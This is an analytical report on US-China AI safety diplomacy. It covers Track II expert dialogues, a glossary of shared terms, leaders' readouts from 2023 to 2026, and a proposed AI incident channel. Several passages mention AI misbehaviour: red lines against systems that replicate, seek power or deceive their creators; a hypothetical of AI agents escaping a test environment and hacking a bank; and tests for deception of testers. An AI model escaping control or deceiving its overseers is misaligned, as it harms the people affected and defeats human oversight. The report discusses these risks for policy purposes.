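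The participants published nothing for the first few years. Before early meetings, each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these memos were among its most useful products. If Americans believe that Chinese developers do not understand the dangers and will rush ahead, they have a reason to take fewer precautions too. Each side learned from the memos that the other did understand the dangers. This kind of information could move two wary governments towards restraint, if it reaches them.

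The teams also played out crisis scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider designed many of them so that nobody could tell which country's AI had malfunctioned. When the experts met in person, they played on mixed teams.

Their main publication is a glossary that gives separate American and Chinese definitions of the same terms. It first appeared in August 2024, and the teams had added ten terms by January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and defined nine at a meeting in Munich in February 2025. The work is slow, but an unnoticed difference in meaning can ruin an agreement. If one government thinks "human control" means that a person approves each strike and the other thinks it means that a person can switch the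 system off, both could sign the same promise and later accuse each other of breaking it.

The participants also agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle in November 2024, and Kahl proudly presented this as something the dialogue had brought to light. This is the closest match between the dialogue's conclusions and an official text, but weak evidence of influence. The United States had already adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022, while Kahl was at the Pentagon, so the dialogue may have taken the idea from the government. The Chinese participants could still have helped make it acceptable in Beijing, but no public record shows that they did.

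In a second, more recent match, Xiao proposed an AI incident channel four months before the White House took steps towards one in September 2026, though the Hugging Face break-in could also explain those steps.

### The scientists' red lines and Concordia AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists to discuss extreme risks. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao among the signatories. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Five meetings have taken place since October 2023, in Oxfordshire, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay.

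In Beijing in March 2024, the experts agreed on five red lines that AI should not cross. These cover systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators" (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*) and systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice later that year, they added a way to enforce the red lines. Developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross them, and an international body would coordinate the checks.

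Concordia AI, a Beijing research group, works between the two countries year-round. Its founder, Brian Tse, was previously affiliated with an AI governance research centre in Oxford. The group has written reports with the Carnegie Endowment and hosted safety forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference made it an official governance adviser in 2025. Its English newsletter explains Chinese rules and debates to foreigners. This mainly helps Americans understand China, though a group working on AI safety has reason to highlight Chinese statements that sound receptive to its concerns.

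Official texts show only faint traces of these dialogues. Xi's April 2025 remarks resembled documents from the Chinese AI safety association, and Tsinghua, where Yao works, is one of the institutions behind it. But no evidence shows that the wording came from meetings with foreigners. The borrowing is clearer in the essay that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations published during Trump's visit in May 2026. Concordia AI notes that the essay cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, to argue that AI was advancing rapidly. However, the institute is a think tank, and the report is not a product of the dialogues.

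### Whether the right people are in the room

The participants in these dialogues don't represent their countries' policymakers. Scientists who sign statements about extreme risks are more worried than most of their colleagues. Views in the Brookings-Tsinghua group are more mixed. At the 2025 event, the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, and Xiao described fierce debate about it in China. But Schneider pointed out that nobody present could speak for either country's armed forces. China Focus adds that the Americans in such talks and the analysts who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly belong to separate professional circles.

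The Soviet scientists at Pugwash were hardly representative either. If they mattered, it was because their leaders respected them. By that standard, the American side's problem is access to leaders, which can end suddenly when administrations change. The administration Kahl had served left office ten days after he spoke.

Foreign observers usually worry that Chinese participants say what the state wants. Two of the bodies in the safety association have direct government ties, and foreign colleagues cannot easily tell a Chinese expert's own view from an official one. The Soviet government likewise chose who could attend Pugwash and watched them there. One participant was a KGB agent, but he may have passed the American arguments on to the Soviet leadership. An expert close to the state is less candid but better able to pass arguments on to it, so Americans should give less weight to what Chinese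 participants say in public than to what they ask about in private.

Vagueness is a more serious weakness. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two sites, which the other could count. The scientists' red lines forbid AI that improves itself "autonomously", but leading companies already use AI to help build its successors, so someone has to decide how much help is too much. Experts are also vague about trade. In a consensus text from another unofficial dialogue, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), participants agreed that the goals behind each side's recent measures were "difficult to assess". That may well be true, but it does not help an official decide which measure to change. Defenders of these dialogues can reply that negotiators, not scientists, wrote the ABM Treaty's limits, and that experts only need to give negotiators a starting point.

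### Getting the results to officials

China Focus observes that no mechanism feeds the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary into the work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The essay proposes liaisons between the dialogues and both countries' standards bodies. China is closer to having such a link because Zhou Bowen, a leader of the AI safety group on China's main cybersecurity standards committee, also heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the scientists' 2025 meeting.

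The essay also recommends that governments hire people from the dialogues. It gives the example of Jade Leung, who worked on AI governance at Oxford and became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Her career shows that people can carry ideas into government, but the government she joined was a friendly one. An American official who had spent years meeting Chinese experts might face awkward questions about loyalty, as Bohr did.

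Regular briefings for Congress would be easier to arrange. China Focus suggests presenting them as a source of intelligence about Chinese thinking, which even a legislator who opposes any deal with Beijing might want. It also recommends that Chinese institutions publish their research methods and accept outside review, so that foreigners have more reason to trust joint findings.

China Focus doubted that the two governments would set up any AI framework of their own under Trump, so it urged experts to prepare for a later opening. In May 2026, sooner than China Focus had expected, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. The following month, Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) presented the centre's work with Brookings alongside the new talks. A shared glossary is now useful to officials who have to define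 an AI incident in writing. If its definitions appear in their documents, that would be stronger evidence of expert influence than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

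## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and why

The United States and China have not published any signed agreement with each other on AI. Their commitments appear in readouts, the summaries that each government issues after a meeting. If both readouts include the same promise, the leaders probably made it, though neither government is legally bound to keep it. If only one government reports it, the other may have understood the conversation differently or may not want to be held to it.

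| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In one government's account | Raised without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 (Biden and Xi) | Plans for government talks on AI | | |
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials) | | | Chinese misuse of AI; American technology restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | | |
| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Official talks on AI | | |
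| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A regular AI dialogue; a channel for AI incidents | US: both sides will call AI "super intelligence" | |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | | US: humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi's call to coordinate on AI safety |

### The Biden-Xi talks of 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside two weeks after both countries endorsed the declaration at Britain's AI summit. Press reports had predicted a joint ban on AI in drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. The leaders agreed only that their governments would talk about AI risks.

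Officials held those talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but the two delegations had different priorities. The Americans, from the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced systems. The Chinese most wanted to discuss American technology controls, which the Americans had said in advance were not up for negotiation. A diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting as part of its wider relationship with Washington. Afterwards the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

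The two governments made their one substantive commitment of the Biden years in Lima that November, when both said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already made this promise, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China's agreement was therefore new, but Beijing probably gave up little, since there is no sign that Chinese commanders wanted to let a machine make launch decisions. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the promise.

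### From the trade war to the Beijing summit

Official AI talks stopped when Trump returned to office in January 2025. That spring the two countries raised tariffs on each other to more than 100 percent, and the new administration had little interest in AI safety. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October. Xi said there that the two countries could work together on AI, as well as on telecom fraud and infectious diseases (AP, 2025), but no AI talks followed for months.

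The United States and China agreed to begin official talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit led with a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi had proposed. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, both sides mainly hoped to stabilise the relationship, particularly on economic issues. Officials did not meet to discuss AI until four months after the visit.

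### The September agreements

That discussion was part of a round of trade negotiations. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed Chinese officials to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described the session as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Trade negotiators had taken over from the diplomats and security officials who ran the Geneva talks.

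Trump and Xi announced an incident channel before their officials had worked out how it would operate. A person involved on the Chinese side said the schedule had been very tight and the two countries would take up specific issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. But the White House said the next exchange would happen "by November", while the Chinese State Council said "in November". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses the term AI throughout. The name hardly matters, but the difference shows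 that the White House can report an agreement that Beijing's own text does not confirm.

The Chinese foreign ministry also said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This is a weaker commitment than a signed memorandum, and the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. If the armed forces sign it, the memorandum could matter for AI too. If a drone malfunctioned near Taiwan, generals would have to deal with it first, and they would need to reach each other faster than two finance ministries could.

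### Shenzhen and the missing November session

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

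Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump spoke about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and farm exports in his opening remarks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but mentions no agreement on AI.

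The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing confirmed it, the agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

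Bessent gave two versions of the promise in a single sentence. The first covered "any military decisions", while the second said only that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first would require navies to stop using guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because no sailor could approve each shot in time. The second would let navies keep these guns, and each government would decide what counts as major. Xi may have repeated his usual line about human control, and Bessent may have taken it as a commitment about war. Or Xi may have agreed to something that Beijing preferred not to publish. No Chinese text has appeared, so this remains an American claim about what was said.

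It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions it. On 24 November a caption in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the session as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have decided that an hour between the presidents was enough of an "exchange". By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which the two countries set up to negotiate tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and said what would come next. If the AI session happened, neither government has said what it produced.

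### What the incident channel would do

The channel is supposed to let each government warn the other quickly about a serious accident involving its AI. Suppose a group of AI agents from an American laboratory escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for a National Security Agency operation and retaliate. A quick warning from Washington, explaining that the intrusion was an accident and how to recognise the agents, could prevent retaliation and help the bank shut them out.

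The warning would work only if Beijing believed it, since a government that had attacked deliberately would also call the attack an accident. Technical details that Chinese engineers could check for themselves would make the warning more credible, but would also reveal how the American model works and which safeguards failed.

Nobody has said publicly which incidents would qualify. Berkowitz noted in September that the threshold for a notification and its content were both unclear. Little had changed by mid-November, when public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian suggested that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They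 could then settle how soon a government must report an incident, what it must share and what happens if it fails to report.

The closer precedent for the channel is the accidents agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. That threshold was fairly easy to apply, because few accidents met it and governments owned all the warheads. Some people have instead compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which carried messages of any kind between leaders.

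AI incidents usually begin inside companies, as the Hugging Face break-in did, so a government may not learn of one in time to warn anyone. Because Washington's main arrangements with AI developers are voluntary, American officials might have nothing to send through the channel until a company chose to report an incident. Beijing has more power to demand reports from Chinese companies, but managers who expect to be punished for an accident have a reason to hide it.

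Governments also have reasons not to report AI accidents. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had escaped control, American officials could use the report to argue for tighter chip restrictions. Washington might fear that Chinese diplomats would quote an American report at the United Nations. Yuyuan Tantian proposes penalties for failing to report, but these would be hard to apply because if one government hid an accident well, the other wouldn't know about it. The channel is most likely to carry news of accidents that the other side would have noticed anyway. These reports would still be useful, because the other side might otherwise mistake such accidents for attacks.

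Nothing published obliges the receiving government to act, or even to reply. China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A refusal to respond could do more harm in an AI accident, because the receiving government may have to do most of the work of containing it. If escaped Chinese AI agents were running on rented servers in Virginia, Beijing could warn Washington but would have to rely on Americans to switch the servers off.

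### Why the two governments agreed

Growing alarm about AI is one possible cause, and the timing gives it some support. The October 2025 trade truce did not by itself lead to AI talks, although Xi had suggested AI as a subject. Trump and Xi agreed to talks only in May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic's Mythos model frightened the US Treasury. The man who led the Treasury's response also pressed for the incident channel in September. But in May Trump was also making his first visit to China since the truce, so he might have agreed to talks even without Mythos.

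The content of the September agreement is better evidence of alarm than its timing. In 2023 the leaders promised only to talk, but in 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, they announced a channel for that kind of accident. Companies were asking for something similar. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

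Trump showed little alarm about AI before or after the summit. If changed beliefs about risk mattered, they were probably Bessent's beliefs about accidents and hacking, and Trump let him act on them because the result required no sacrifice.

The trade truce explains why the AI talks are held between trade negotiators, and much of the timing. AI talks stopped during the tariff war and resumed under Bessent, who also runs the trade talks for the United States. At the September summit, the leaders also extended the truce to 10 January 2027. A dialogue on AI risks gives negotiators another result to announce when they are stuck on something harder, such as rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics that China put under export restrictions in 2025. The truce explains less well why they chose AI incidents in particular, since they could have announced something on fentanyl or students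 instead.

Bessent has offered another explanation, that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). The two men are friendly in public, and Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Biden and Xi had a much cooler relationship and still agreed on nuclear weapons, so agreement does not require a warm relationship. The meetings themselves may matter more. Nearly every US-China commitment on AI was announced at a leaders' meeting, and the only separate official session known to have taken place, in Geneva, produced nothing. Officials preparing a summit need results for their leaders to announce, and a dialogue is easy to arrange.

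Both governments also have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with powerful AI. Analysts told ABC News that AI-assisted terrorism could endanger both countries, and Xi spoke in the Oval Office about preventing misuse. This shared interest should make cooperation easier, because neither country gains when a hacker attacks the other's hospitals. But the published sentences on the dialogue and the channel don't mention criminals or terrorists. Bessent's concern about misuse is also partly a complaint about China. In November he described Chinese models as the danger, saying that people were using them in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

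A wish to look responsible best fits the modesty of the agreements, because an announcement is enough to earn that kind of credit. Bessent came close to stating this motive when he told his New York audience that the two nations needed to show they could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". Three days after the September summit ended, China's foreign ministry described its own role in AI governance as "constructive and responsible" and repeated that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). If image were the only motive, however, a vaguer declaration would have been enough, and Bessent would have had little reason to spend the weekend before the summit on an incident channel.

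Several of these motives probably contributed to the talks, and their relative importance affects whether the talks will last. If the talks depend on the truce, they could end in January if the truce does. They should survive a new tariff dispute if they depend on fear of accidents, and might grow stronger after another break-in. Nobody can tell which motive matters most, because the talks have not yet been through a serious quarrel.

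### Global rules and new chip restrictions

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Both actions may seem at odds with promoting a dialogue on shared dangers.

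Trump's positions are consistent if his aim is to keep the American lead. A dialogue and an incident channel leave American companies free to build whatever they like, while global rules might restrict them. Chip restrictions slow down their competitors. In September he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails. Bessent makes the same distinction, insisting that human involvement in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition".

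The argument holds for accident warnings, which help both countries even while they race, but it is weaker for military AI. A rule requiring human approval of every major operation could slow an army down, and a commander who thought the enemy had dropped the rule would be tempted to drop it too. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

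The Treasury and the Commerce Department differed over chips, though Bessent played this down. He said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best that China could buy.

Even before the new rules, a China Daily editorial of 12 November complained that Washington was contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports. But Beijing did not let the dispute spoil the summit. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the Chinese readout does not mention chips. Chinese officials had made the same complaint central to the Geneva talks. They may now think the truce matters more than the argument, or may be saving the subject for later negotiations. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test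 the goodwill.

### What to ask for next

The most modest proposal is to exchange technical knowledge, starting with the testing methods Bessent mentioned. American and Chinese engineers could compare how they check whether a model deceives its testers or tries to copy itself. Neither country would have to slow its AI development, and each would be safer if the other's tests improved. The main objection is that knowing how to test for a dangerous skill can also help people build it. Officials could begin with tests for loss of control, which neither country wants, and leave out those for biological weapons or hacking.

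Xiao Qian and other Chinese experts also favour narrow steps, such as shared definitions and incident reports. So does George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, but he told Ng that the two governments might do better to begin with easy subjects such as farm trade and build trust before tackling AI and chips. AI changes every few months, so building trust this way may take too long, though the approach would be sensible if AI were changing slowly.

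Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in Caixin, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would move the talks from accidents to prevention. It would also require more of Washington than of Beijing, because China already makes companies register and assess many AI services before offering them to the public, while Trump's June order expressly avoided licensing. Since Trump rejects mandatory checks at home, he is unlikely to accept them in a deal with Xi.

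American states might be able to cooperate with China without him. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow, but that California could try things out first and build trust. California has worked with Chinese ministries on climate change, and several of the leading American AI laboratories are based in the state. But the Constitution does not let states make treaties, and a state cannot promise anything about military AI or export controls. The Trump administration is also challenging state AI laws in court.

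Some experts want limits on AI modelled on nuclear arms control, but reliable methods of inspection do not exist yet. The presidents also seem to have little interest in binding limits. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If they would not commit to talks even about missiles, which governments have decades of experience in counting, a treaty limiting AI training is unlikely any time soon. Research on inspections makes more sense for now, so that a later president who wants a treaty can enforce it.

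The sharpest disagreement is over whether to offer China chips in return for safety commitments. Supporters argue that China wants access to chips more than anything else from the United States on AI, so the offer might persuade Beijing to accept limits it would otherwise refuse.

Opponents reply that such a bargain is unequal, because Washington cannot take back the chips once Nvidia has delivered them, while Beijing could drop its safety promises without anyone noticing. As long as neither country can verify the other's promises, this objection is convincing against selling chips outright. It is less convincing against renting out computing power in data centres outside China, since the owner can cut off a customer whose government breaks its promises. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this kind of access in November.

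Bessent has left little room for such a trade, since he treats chip controls and AI safety as separate subjects. Beijing may not accept that separation for long. Chinese officials raised concerns about American economic and trade restrictions in an early November call with the US trade representative, according to *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce runs out. Their negotiators will have tariffs to settle there, and the incident channel still has no public threshold or staff.
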